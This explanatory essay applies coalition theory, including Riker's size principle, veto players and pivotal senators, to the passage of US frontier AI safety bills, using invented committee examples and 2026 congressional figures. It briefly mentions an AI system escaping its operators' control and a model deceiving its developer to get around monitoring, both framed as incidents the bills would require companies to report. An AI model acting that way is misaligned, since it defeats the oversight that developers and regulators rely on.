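# Minimal winning and oversized coalitions in AI risk advocacy

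## Votes, allies and the price of support

AI risk advocacy is the effort to win laws against catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped build, or harm from an AI system that escapes its operators' control. Advocates in the United States work largely through state legislatures and Congress, where a bill needs a certain number of votes, and they have to decide how many partners to recruit and what to give each of them. Political scientists have long studied this decision in other settings. They distinguish a minimal winning coalition, which would lose if any one member left, from an oversized coalition, which has votes to spare. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that, under certain conditions, rational coalitions grow just large enough to win, and later writers have tried to explain why many real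 ones grow larger.

### Legislators vote, allies campaign

The word "coalition" can refer to two different groups. A voting coalition consists of the legislators who vote for a bill, together with any executive (a governor or the president) whose signature it needs. A campaign alliance consists of the organisations, companies and public figures who campaign together for or against a bill but cannot vote on it. For example, more than a hundred organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter to congressional leaders.

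An ally without a vote can still raise a bill's chance of passing. In an invented example, a state committee of five is considering a bill that would require large AI companies to publish safety plans and report accidents. The bill needs three votes. Adams and Baker are for it, Dunn and Evans are against it, and Cruz is undecided. Left alone, Cruz has a 30% chance of voting yes. A nurses' union has four thousand members in Cruz's district, where Cruz won the last election by nine hundred votes. If the union writes to those members and holds a meeting in the district, Cruz's chance of voting yes rises to 70%, which adds 40 percentage points to the bill's chance of passing. The same work in Adams's district would add nothing, because Adams is already voting yes.

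People without a vote in a legislature can also help defeat a bill. In Utah, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia wrote a bill on advanced AI, HB 286, which cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House had written to the Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. It is hard to know how many senators the letter influenced, and such efforts sometimes fail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in 2026, but he signed it.

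### Counting on a committee of five

On the invented committee, any group of three or more wins. Each of the ten possible trios is a minimal winning coalition, because losing any member would leave it with only two votes. The five possible groups of four and the full committee are oversized. A surplus member is one the coalition could lose and still win.

If Dunn joins Adams, Baker and Cruz in voting yes, each of the four is a surplus member, because any one of them could leave and the bill would still have the three votes it needs. But only one can leave, because the bill then needs all three who remain. Whether a member is surplus depends on who else is in the coalition at the time, so a sponsor who treats all four as expendable may lose two of them, and the bill would then fail.

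Before Dunn's change of mind, Cruz was the pivotal member, the one whose choice decides whether the coalition wins. A holdout is a potential member who withholds support to get something, and a concession is what the sponsor gives in return for support. A concession can be a change to the bill, such as an exemption for a company with offices in Cruz's district, or a benefit outside the bill, such as help with a road that Cruz wants built.

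### What frontier AI bills contain

Many current proposals target frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Lawmakers usually identify them by computing power and revenue. A detailed federal example is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It covers any company that has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the duties increase with the company's size.

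Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan would have to state at what point the company would consider a model's abilities dangerous, how it assesses whether a model has reached that point, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed the plan. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. These incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

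Companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would face a harder test. They would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the plan is good enough, rather than whether the company followed it. The standard is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

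According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day.

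Other proposals combine these elements differently. Fiefia's Utah bill required the published plan and incident reports within 15 days, and gave whistleblowers a right to sue. It also required a child protection plan for widely used chatbots that minors could reach, which gives child-safety groups a reason to care about a bill otherwise about catastrophes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar list from the Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders: mandatory incident reports, government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and liability rules.

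### Who takes part

Safety groups, whose main concern is harm from advanced AI, do much of the organising. One such nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September 2026. The speakers included senators from both parties, the president of the American Federation of Teachers and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, according to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*. The two best-known speakers were the left-wing populist Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and the right-wing populist Steve Bannon, a nationalist broadcaster who once worked for President Trump.

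Sanders and Bannon probably don't belong to one campaign alliance. They spoke one after the other, but Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the “tech oligarchs”* (2026) reports that Sanders's spokesperson said they were not coordinating. They also want different things. Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans across the board. To pass it, he would need a voting coalition that included himself. Bannon wants the president to act without waiting for Congress, which would require only the president's decision.

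Frontier AI developers appear on more than one side. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Bannon told the assembly that companies asking for safety rules were after "a moat, a cartel". An advocate who brings in a developer may therefore have trouble keeping populists who share Bannon's view, and one who brings in those populists may have trouble keeping developers.

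Unions and child-safety groups often have other worries about AI. The signers of the June letter that Demand Progress published include the Service Employees International Union, the Writers Guild of America West, ParentsTogether Action and the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group. They listed harms ranging from sexualised chatbot conversations with children and biased hiring to chemical and biological weapons. They could agree on what to oppose without agreeing on which harm matters most.

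Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, signed the same letter, and Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a separate one that month. State legislators vote on AI bills at home. In a fight over a federal bill they are campaigners like the unions, although they know first-hand what a state law can do and stand to lose the power to write one. State attorneys general, who enforce such laws, have also campaigned. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) records an appeal to Congress on behalf of 36 of them.

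### Preemption

The state officials were objecting to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, traces the doctrine to the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also find preemption implied, for example when a company cannot obey both the federal and the state rule, or when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. A savings clause protects specified kinds of state law from preemption.

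How much state law survives federal preemption depends on whether Congress sets a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling bars states from going beyond the federal rule, while a floor preempts only weaker state laws. ChangeLab Solutions cites the federal Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since states may set stricter pollution standards than the federal ones but not looser ones. Suppose Congress gave AI companies 30 days to report an incident. A ceiling would preempt a state law with a 15-day deadline, but a floor would not. Either would preempt a state law that allowed 60 days.

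Companies that operate nationwide have an interest in a ceiling because it would leave them one set of duties to meet. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, made the industry's case at a December 2026 panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). He said that states may define AI products differently, and that the cost of inconsistent rules falls hardest on small firms, some of which may withdraw from a state altogether. In *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter from a rival campaign alliance, Americans for Prosperity likewise asks for "a single, predictable standard". By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's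 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity, so it is better evidence of how much the industry wants preemption than of what preemption would save.

The opponents' argument is mostly about time. Fiefia, on the same panel, accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objected to freezing state law for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Signers of the June letter suspected that the industry simply wants to stop states from regulating at all. A company could want a federal ceiling with either strong or weak federal duties under it, and those would be very different laws.

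A floor is worth much less to developers, who would gain a common minimum but still have to meet each stricter state law. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 Trahan proposed to turn that clause into a floor (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

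### Missing votes, chances and prices

Whether to take on a partner depends on how many votes the bill still lacks, how likely the partner is to deliver them, and what the partner asks in return.

An ally's value depends on how many votes a bill lacks. When the invented bill lacked one vote, the nurses' union raised its chance of passing from 30% to 70%. Suppose instead that Baker is also undecided, with a 30% chance of voting yes, and decides independently of Cruz. The bill now lacks two votes, and its chance of passing is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The union can still raise Cruz's chance of voting yes to 70%, which raises the bill's chance to 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. The same work now adds 12 points instead of 40. If three members are already certain to vote yes, it adds nothing, at least until one of them wavers.

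A partner should be judged by how much it raises the chance of winning a vote. The union raises the chance of winning Cruz's vote from 30% to 70%, so its contribution is 40 points, not 70. In any real campaign such numbers are guesses, and partners have a reason to guess high.

Suppose the union will campaign for the bill only if it also requires hospitals to consult staff before they introduce AI tools. Baker, until now a certain yes, has a hospital company in his district. If the clause cuts his probability of voting yes to 50%, the bill's chance with the union is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, only slightly better than the 30% it had without the union. If his probability falls below about 43%, accepting the union's condition makes the bill less likely to pass.

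A concession can also make the law worse. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released before the FRONTIER Act, combined safety duties for developers with a three-year limit on state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but still "net-negative as written" because it would preempt state laws. On that view, the draft's supporters would have been worse off if they had won enough votes to pass it unchanged.

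Some partners ask for little in return for their support, while others refuse to trade. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, praised the FRONTIER Act in a statement on Capitol Releases and asked, among other things, that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. In a letter on Transparency International U.S.'s website (2025), whistleblower groups backed a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers but wrote that such protections were "in no way a fair exchange" for sweeping preemption. They argued that a right to report violations is worth little once the laws that companies might violate are gone.

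Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act involves all three quantities. Obernolte had not signed on to the floor by the start of December, and Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan may go ahead without him. After the November elections, Democrats hold at least 259 seats in the incoming House, where 218 make a majority. If they vote together, Obernolte is a surplus member there, and Trahan would gain no vote she needs by keeping the uniform national standard he wants. He might still help win support in the Senate, where Democrats have 56 of the 100 seats, or from the Republican president, whose signature the bill needs.

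## The size principle and the conditions it needs

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), Riker applied game theory to politics and argued for the size principle, which holds that under certain conditions "only minimum winning coalitions occur".

The conditions are demanding. There must be more than two players, and the contest must be zero-sum, meaning the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. Players must be able to make side payments, which are transfers to other players in return for cooperation. They must be rational, which for Riker meant choosing the option with the larger payoff. He thought that what people want in politics is to win. Players must also have perfect information, meaning each knows what the others have done.

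Riker also gave a looser version of the principle for real politics, in which people build coalitions as large as they believe they need. In *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, a history of Riker's book, Damiani (2026) points out that this version is hard to refute, because whenever a coalition turns out too large, a defender can say that its builders were unsure of their votes.

### Dividing a prize of 100

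Suppose the invented committee of five is dividing $100 million of road money instead of voting on an AI bill. It takes three votes to win. The winners share the money equally and the losers get nothing.

| Members in the winning coalition | Each winner gets | Each loser gets | Winner's gain over an equal five-way split | Loser's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3 | 0 | 13.3 | 20 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
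| 5 | 20 | no losers | 0 | no losers |

As the last two columns show, the contest is zero-sum because the three winners together gain 40 over an equal split, which is the total the two losers lose.

If all five members share the money, any four of them can drop the fifth and gain 5 each. Any three of those four can then drop the fourth and gain another 8.3 each. The process stops at three because a pair can't win.

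The fourth member, Dunn, might try to stay by asking for less. If Dunn accepts 10, the other three share 90 and get 30 each, which is still less than 33.3. The other three lose nothing by keeping Dunn only if Dunn accepts nothing, and then Dunn gains nothing by staying. Unequal shares don't help either. Any three members could take the whole 100, so a group of four holds together only if the shares of every trio inside it add up to at least 100. There are four such trios, and each member belongs to three of them, so the group would need 400 ÷ 3, or about 133, but it has only 100 to divide.

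This argument determines the coalition's size but not its members. If Adams, Baker and Cruz agree to take 33.3 each, Dunn and Evans can offer Cruz 40 to join them and keep 30 each. Adams can then make an offer to Dunn, and so on.

The result also depends on how a coalition's value changes with its size. On the committee, the winners' joint gain over an equal split falls from 40 to 20 to 0 as members join. Riker also considered contests in which a coalition's value rises with its size up to a peak. In those contests he ruled out only coalitions larger than the peak size, so even by his account a coalition larger than the bare minimum can be rational if the extra members add value.

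### Paying to stay in

Butterworth (1971), in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*, challenged the size principle with a five-player game in which the fourth member of a coalition pays to stay in it. As Damiani describes the game in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, three winners gain 10 each and the two losers lose 15 each. If four win, they gain 5 each and the lone loser loses 20. A fourth member facing expulsion would fall from 5 to −15, so he offers each of his three partners 6 to let him stay. They then get 11 each and he gets −13. All four do better than if he were expelled, so the coalition stays at four.

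The trick works because a player who loses alone does worse than one who loses with others. Keeping the fourth member in makes the fifth lose another 5, which the four can divide among themselves. The road money offers no such gain, because a loser gets nothing either way. Hardin (1976), in *Hollow Victory*, generalized this. He argued that in games where a coalition's worth depends only on its size, Riker's proof works only if every member of every losing group already does as badly as the game allows. That is true of the road money but not of Butterworth's game.

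Riker replied that three players with 11 each have 33 between them, while the rules let a trio win only 30. This reply isn't convincing, because the 33 is the 20 that four players win together plus 13 that the fourth pays from his own money, and Riker's own conditions allow side payments.

Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, found a better defence. Neither Riker nor Butterworth had said what makes a division stable, and Butterworth had the fifth player do nothing while the others agreed to take 20 points from him. In a rejoinder, *Minimum Winning Coalitions Reconsidered* (1974), Shepsle noted that this player has 30 points to bargain with, the 20 he would otherwise lose plus the 10 he could expect as one of three winners. He could, for example, offer two of the others 12 each, more than the 11 they have, and keep 6, which would produce a coalition of three again. Shepsle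 concluded that bargaining pushes coalitions toward minimal size but doesn't keep them there unless one assumes more about what the players intend and can do.

Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith completed the proof in an unpublished 1975 paper. They required that every subgroup of a coalition receive at least what it could win by itself. This condition rules out the foursome on the committee, and Shepsle had already acknowledged that the size principle follows immediately from it. The proof is sound, but the condition is almost the same as the conclusion, since a surplus member is by definition someone the other members could win without.

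Another result in their paper matters more to a campaigner. Damiani reports that in contests where a coalition's worth depends only on whether it wins, a winning coalition that meets the condition is either minimal or includes members who would do just as well outside it. Under Riker's logic, a sponsor therefore has no reason to turn away a legislator who asks for nothing.

### Lopsided votes in Congress

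Votes in the US House of Representatives are often far from close, and Hardin wrote that they "overwhelmingly" violate the size principle. More than a fifth were nearly unanimous. Hardin guessed that the winning side averaged about 74%, based on data that the political scientist David Koehler had used to support Riker. In a House of 435 that would be roughly 322 votes, over a hundred more than a majority. Hardin concluded that the House doesn't usually play the kind of game Riker described, and he doubted that the principle applies to large bodies.

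Riker had already addressed this in his book, arguing that leaders who are unsure of their votes will seek more than they need. He also proposed a different test, watching what leaders do once they know they have too many supporters. His main example was Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829. The rival Federalist party had collapsed after the War of 1812, and nearly every politician claimed to be on Jackson's side. According to Riker, Jackson drove some of them out because a party containing two conflicting interests can satisfy neither. The example fits the theory, but Riker selected it and a few others from American and European history, and so few hand-picked cases can't outweigh the record of the House.

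Roll calls are also limited as evidence because they count everyone who voted yes, including members who got nothing for their vote and just liked the bill or feared their voters. McKelvey and Smith's result allows for such members. Hardin's figures therefore refute the prediction that winning sides will be narrow, but they don't show whether leaders give concessions to more members than they need. Showing that would require a record of who received what.

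*A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms* (Weingast 1979) examines a case where members clearly do receive something. Bills that fund local projects often pass almost unanimously, with a project for nearly every district. Suppose each of five districts wants a project that is worth $10 million to it and costs $6 million, and all five split the total cost equally. If a coalition of three funds only its own projects, the total is $18 million, or $3.6 million per district. Each member comes out $6.4 million ahead, while the two outsiders each pay $3.6 million and get no project. If the bill funds all five projects, each district pays $6 million and comes out $4 million ahead.

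A member who is already one of the three prefers the trio. A member who doesn't yet know who will be in it has a three-in-five chance of gaining $6.4 million and a two-in-five chance of losing $3.6 million, an average gain of $2.4 million. Including everyone would give each member a certain $4 million, so all five would gain by agreeing to it beforehand.

The result depends on the projects being worth more than they cost, so the contest isn't zero-sum. If each project were worth exactly $6 million, members would gain nothing on average under either arrangement. The result also depends on members keeping the agreement after they learn they could be in the winning trio. Weingast accepted that minimal coalitions are the stable outcome when a bare majority is free to decide. He explained near-unanimous votes by arguing that legislators prefer to give up that freedom.

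### Fewest members or fewest votes

When some players control more votes than others, a "minimal" winning coalition can mean one that would lose its majority if any member left, or one that also has the fewest total votes. *When is Size a Liability?* (Brams and Fishburn, 1995) distinguishes the two.

Another of Riker's historical cases shows the difference. In 1825 the House had to choose a president, with one vote for each of 24 states and 13 needed to win. By Riker's count, John Quincy Adams had nine states, Andrew Jackson seven, William Crawford four and Henry Clay four. Clay was out of the running but could pass his support to someone else. Every member is critical in four possible coalitions:

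- Quincy Adams and Clay, with 13 states
- Quincy Adams and Crawford, with 13
- Jackson, Crawford and Clay, with 15
- Quincy Adams and Jackson, with 16

Only two coalitions have the smallest possible weight, 13 states. Clay and Crawford each belong to one, and Jackson belongs to neither, although he had almost twice as many states as either man. Clay joined Quincy Adams, who won with exactly 13 states and made Clay his secretary of state.

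Brams and Fishburn found that, for this reason, lighter players can have more bargaining power than heavier ones. They softened the claim in *Minimal winning coalitions in weighted-majority voting games* (Fishburn and Brams, 1996), reporting that a player's weight makes little difference to its power in either direction when the lightest coalitions form. The two meanings coincide on a committee where each legislator has one vote, but they differ when a sponsor bargains with leaders who each bring a bloc of votes. A leader with 30 votes is then a poor recruit for a sponsor who needs four, if leaders of larger blocs demand more and another leader can supply the four.

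### Partners who agree

The size principle assumes that players care about their share of the winnings and not about what the coalition does. Robert Axelrod, in *Conflict of Interest* (1970), argued that parties prefer partners with similar views because they will have less to quarrel over. He expected governing coalitions to consist of parties adjacent on the left-right spectrum, with no party skipped.

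On Axelrod's account, a coalition can have more seats than it needs for a majority. Take a parliament of 100 seats in which the left has 40, the centre-left 5, the centre 15 and the right 40. The left and the centre together have a majority of 55. Axelrod would expect them to include the centre-left as well, because it sits between them, although they don't need its five seats. Including it requires little compromise on policy, since what it wants already lies between their positions.

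In Abram de Swaan's *Coalition Theories and Cabinet Formations* (1973), each party tries to join the winning coalition whose policy it expects to be closest to its own. A winning coalition needs a majority, but a party may prefer a larger one to a smaller one if the larger one's policy would suit it better. Both writers had in mind parties forming governments, which must agree on many issues over several years. Legislators voting on a single bill need to agree on much less, though they must still agree on its text.

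### The conditions in AI risk law

A fight over an AI bill certainly has more than two players, but whether it is zero-sum depends on the stake. If a law lowers the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.6%, it does so for people in both Adams's and Evans's districts, and a fifth vote for the law doesn't reduce that benefit. Other stakes are more like the road money. Only a few legislators can take credit for writing a bill, and when Congress sets a ceiling, the states lose authority.

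Riker knew that pure conflict is only part of politics. He defended assuming it for elections and votes, where one side wins and the other loses, and for disputes that the participants experience as pure conflict. The game theorist Martin Shubik reviewed the manuscript for Riker's publisher, in a report that Damiani found in the archives. He thought that Riker relied too heavily on the assumption, but that much of the analysis would hold without it, since interests can be opposed in other kinds of games too. Shubik's point applies to AI risk advocacy, because people who all want a lower risk of catastrophe can still fight over the text of a law.

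Riker's idea of rationality fits less well. A politician who wants above all to win will accept whatever text gets the votes, but an advocate who wants less risk may prefer defeat to the passage of some laws, as Bullock did with the Great American AI Act.

Information is far from perfect too, since sponsors have to guess how colleagues will vote.

Legislators can make side payments by trading help with a road or a vote on another bill. But many concessions in AI bills are changes to the text, which don't work like payments. If Adams gives Dunn $5 million of road money, Dunn gains what Adams loses. If Adams weakens the audit rules to win Dunn's vote, the audits become weaker for everyone, including people in Adams's own district. An exemption for a single company falls somewhere in between. The benefit goes to one recipient, but if that company's model causes a catastrophe, the harm won't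 stay in one district.

### Sharing a prize and diluting a policy

The difference is easiest to see on a scale from weak rules to strict ones, where 0 is no law and 100 is the strictest law anyone has proposed. At 20, developers must publish safety plans. At 50, they must also report incidents and submit to outside audits. At 80, the government can also suspend a dangerous model. Among the members, Adams prefers 90, Baker 70, Cruz 40, Dunn 25 and Evans 10.

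Suppose each member votes for any bill at least as close to their position as having no law. Cruz, at 40, will accept anything up to 80, because 80 and 0 are equally far from 40. Dunn will accept anything up to 50, and Evans anything up to 20. If Adams writes the strictest bill that can win a given number of votes, the results are as follows.

| Votes sought | Strictest possible bill | Distance from Adams | Distance from Baker | Distance from Cruz |
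|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 70 | 50 | 20 |

To win a fourth vote, Adams must give up the government's power to suspend a dangerous model. To win a fifth, Adams must also give up the incident reports and the audits. Adams therefore has a reason to stop at three, as Riker would predict, but the reason is different from Riker's. When four members shared the road money, Dunn's 25 came from the others' shares, and they could see where it had gone. Here the 30 points that the bill loses don't go to anyone, because they represent protection that the law no longer provides.

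Cruz, though, gains from bringing in Dunn, whose vote nobody needs, because the weaker bill at 50 is much closer to what Cruz wants than the bill at 80. All three members would want to keep a fourth out if they were dividing money, but they disagree when they are setting policy, and a moderate already in the coalition may press for a partner the sponsor would rather do without. Damiani describes a related 1978 finding by McKelvey, Peter Ordeshook and Mark Winer that when players care about distance from a preferred policy, a single number can't always express what a coalition is worth. Riker needs such a number to show that a smaller coalition is worth more.

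What Adams gives up for a fourth vote also depends on where the fourth member stands. If Dunn's position were 60 instead of 25, Dunn would accept any bill on the line and would vote for the one at 80 without being asked. Adams would have four votes and give up nothing. When members are dividing road money, any fourth member who wants a share leaves less for the others.

Adams might have good reasons to pay for a fourth vote even when it is expensive. The extra vote insures against a defection and makes the majority harder for an opponent to buy back. Tim Groseclose and James Snyder analysed the second reason.

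Adams may also be able to win Dunn's vote without moving the bill along the line. Dunn might accept 80 in return for a road, or for a child-protection clause like the one in Fiefia's Utah bill. The road comes out of a limited budget, so Riker's arithmetic applies again, and each extra member leaves less for the others. The child-protection clause needn't weaken the rules on catastrophic risk, and Adams can add it as long as Baker and Cruz don't mind.

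## How many votes are enough: veto players and supermajorities

Even with three committee votes, Adams's bill still has to pass two full chambers and be signed by a governor. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, calls each of them a veto player, meaning a person or body that has to agree before the law can change. Tsebelis argues that change gets harder as veto players multiply, as their positions move apart, and as the members within each one come to think alike. The last condition matters because a sponsor who faces a divided chamber can look for a different majority inside it.

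### How each veto player narrows the bill

On the scale used for the invented committee, safety plans are at 20, incident reports and audits at 50, and the power to suspend a model at 80. Suppose the five committee members, at 90, 70, 40, 25 and 10, now make up a whole chamber. A second chamber has five members, at 85, 60, 35, 30 and 15, and the governor is at 15. Everyone still accepts any bill that is at least as close to their own position as the existing law is. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or four of its five members.

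| Who has to agree | Who limits the bill | Strictest bill that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of the first chamber | Cruz, at 40 | 80 |
| A majority of both chambers | The second chamber's middle member, at 35 | 70 |
| A majority of both chambers, and the governor | The governor, at 15 | 30 |
| Four members of each chamber, without the governor | Dunn, at 25 | 50 |

Adams has to remove the power to suspend a model to get the bill through the second chamber. The governor would agree only if Adams also removed the audits and incident reports, but with four votes in each chamber Adams doesn't need the governor's agreement, and the bill can stay at 50. Dunn was a surplus member when Adams needed only three votes on a committee, but here Adams needs Dunn's vote to keep the audits.

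A less hostile governor might make no difference. A governor at 37 would accept anything up to 74, but the second chamber already refuses anything above 70. In his later book *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) calls this absorption, meaning that a veto player whose position lies among those of the others doesn't narrow what can pass. He warns that simply counting veto players can therefore mislead. It also means that only the most reluctant veto player is worth a sponsor's effort to persuade. If Adams needs the signature of the governor at 15, winning over more of the second chamber won't make the bill stricter.

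The existing law also affects which bills can pass. Suppose the state already requires safety plans, so the starting point is 20 instead of 0. Dunn, at 25, now accepts nothing above 30, and the governor accepts nothing stricter than the present law. The strictest bill that can pass falls from 50 to 30, which rules out audits. If the existing law is anywhere between 25 and 40, no change can pass, because Dunn and the governor block a stricter law and Cruz blocks a weaker one. An advocate who accepts a modest law this year may therefore be giving up a stronger one later. This assumes that everyone's position stays the same, but a serious accident or a year of alarming incident reports could change several of them.

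Tsebelis calls the range of laws that could replace the present one its winset. Which of them passes depends on the agenda setter, his term for whoever makes the take-it-or-leave-it offer. Adams would write the bill at 50, while Cruz would write it at 40, which the same four members of each chamber also prefer to no law. Tsebelis expects legislatures to set the agenda in presidential systems, since they write the bills and the executive can only accept or refuse.

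He leaves out deals across issues, such as a vote on this bill in return for a promise about another, because someone who gets enough on other issues will accept almost any outcome on this one. The figures in the table are therefore limits on what can be won through the bill's text alone.

Some of the evidence for the theory comes from Tsebelis's study of laws on working time and working conditions in parliamentary democracies. He found that countries with many veto players passed significant laws less often than countries with one or few, particularly when the players' positions were far apart.

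### The sixtieth senator

Krehbiel, in *Pivotal Politics* (1998), develops a similar idea for the US Congress. If the 100 senators are lined up from the keenest on a bill to the most hostile, a simple majority depends on the 51st. But opponents can stop most bills by refusing to end debate (a filibuster), and the vote to end it (cloture) takes 60 senators. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67. Krehbiel argues that a bill's fate therefore depends on the 60th or 67th senator rather than the 51st.

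Magazinnik's lecture notes in *Introduction to the American Political Process* set out the model in four steps. First, the legislator in the middle proposes a bill or leaves the law alone. Next, the senator whose vote would complete a three-fifths majority decides whether to end debate. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can try to override a veto. The legislator in the middle can foresee the later steps, and so has no reason to propose a bill that will fail at one of them.

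Magazinnik applies the model to two fights. In the first, over an economic stimulus package, the sixtieth senator disliked the existing policy enough to support a bill, but only a more modest one than the president wanted. In the second, over family leave, the president opposed the bill and the legislator needed for an override preferred the existing law, so nothing could pass. That deadlock ended in 1993, when a new president who supported family leave signed the bill. It no longer needed an override, so no legislator had to change their mind.

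The model explains some of the lopsided votes that troubled Riker's critics. A bill written to please the sixtieth senator will usually please many more House members than the 218 needed for a majority, and a bill written to survive a veto needs 290. The members beyond 218 aren't surplus if the bill would fail without them at a later step. But Hardin's rough average for the winning side was about 322 votes, more than an override takes, so supermajority rules can't be the whole explanation.

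Krehbiel's model also leaves out parties, interest groups and local spending that can be traded for votes. It puts every issue on one line and lets any bill reach the floor, whereas in Congress the majority party's leaders decide much of what members vote on. Tests against the record of Congress have given mixed results, and the filibuster seems to have explained little before the 1970s. The model is most useful to an advocate for identifying whose vote a bill still needs, and is less reliable for predicting whether that person will give it.

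### The thresholds in Sacramento and Washington

California's Senate has 40 members and its Assembly has 80. A bill needs 21 votes in the Senate, 41 in the Assembly, and the governor's signature. Overriding a veto takes 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. A bill with the support of 26 senators and 53 assembly members therefore has five and twelve more votes than it needs to pass, but is one vote short of an override in each chamber. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI that both chambers had passed.

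Democrats reached 260 seats in the US House that meets in January 2027 when the Associated Press called a recounted Minnesota race for them on 3 December (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Two Louisiana seats remain open until runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans are ahead in both, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*.

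| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 435 | 100 |
| Votes needed to pass most bills | 218 | 60 to end debate, then a majority |
| Votes needed to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Democrats from January 2027 | 260 | 56 |
| Democrats short of passing a bill by | 0, with 42 to spare | 4 |
| Democrats short of an override by | 30 | 11 |

These figures assume that every member votes. An override needs two-thirds of those voting, so absences would lower the number slightly.

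Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, could lose dozens of Democrats and still pass a bill in the House, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). A party-line AI bill would pass the House easily but fall four votes short of cloture in the Senate. The National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) adds that the president will be able to veto any bill that lacks bipartisan support.

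A sponsor can therefore make a law with either four Republican senators and the president, or 11 Republican senators and 30 Republican representatives, which is a quarter of the party's senators and about one in six of its House members. Each Democratic senator who votes no adds one to the number of Republican senators needed for the first route. The second route looks difficult. Lau and colleagues report that the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has more than two dozen members from both parties combined, so it probably couldn't supply 30 Republican votes even if all its Republican members were willing to defy a Republican president.

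Whether an extra vote helps depends on whether the president will sign the bill. If he will, the 61st senator adds only insurance against a defection. If he won't, the 61st to 66th senators add nothing unless the sponsor can also find a 67th, and 290 votes in the House. A sponsor who weakens a bill to go from 60 senators to 64 may therefore get a more impressive vote without improving the bill's chance of becoming law. It makes sense to find out first what the president would sign, because with his agreement the sponsor needs 72 fewer votes in the House and seven fewer in the Senate. His terms could be demanding. According to Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, President Trump promised in December 2025 to sign an executive order creating "One Rulebook" for AI, which suggests that he might want federal preemption in return.

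Ending the filibuster would let Democrats pass a bill with their own 56 senators, but the president could still veto it, and the change would not help them override the veto.

### What budget reconciliation can carry

Reconciliation is a special procedure for budget bills. It limits Senate debate to 20 hours, so opponents can't filibuster and a simple majority is enough to pass the bill. The 56 Democrats could pass such a bill without any Republican votes.

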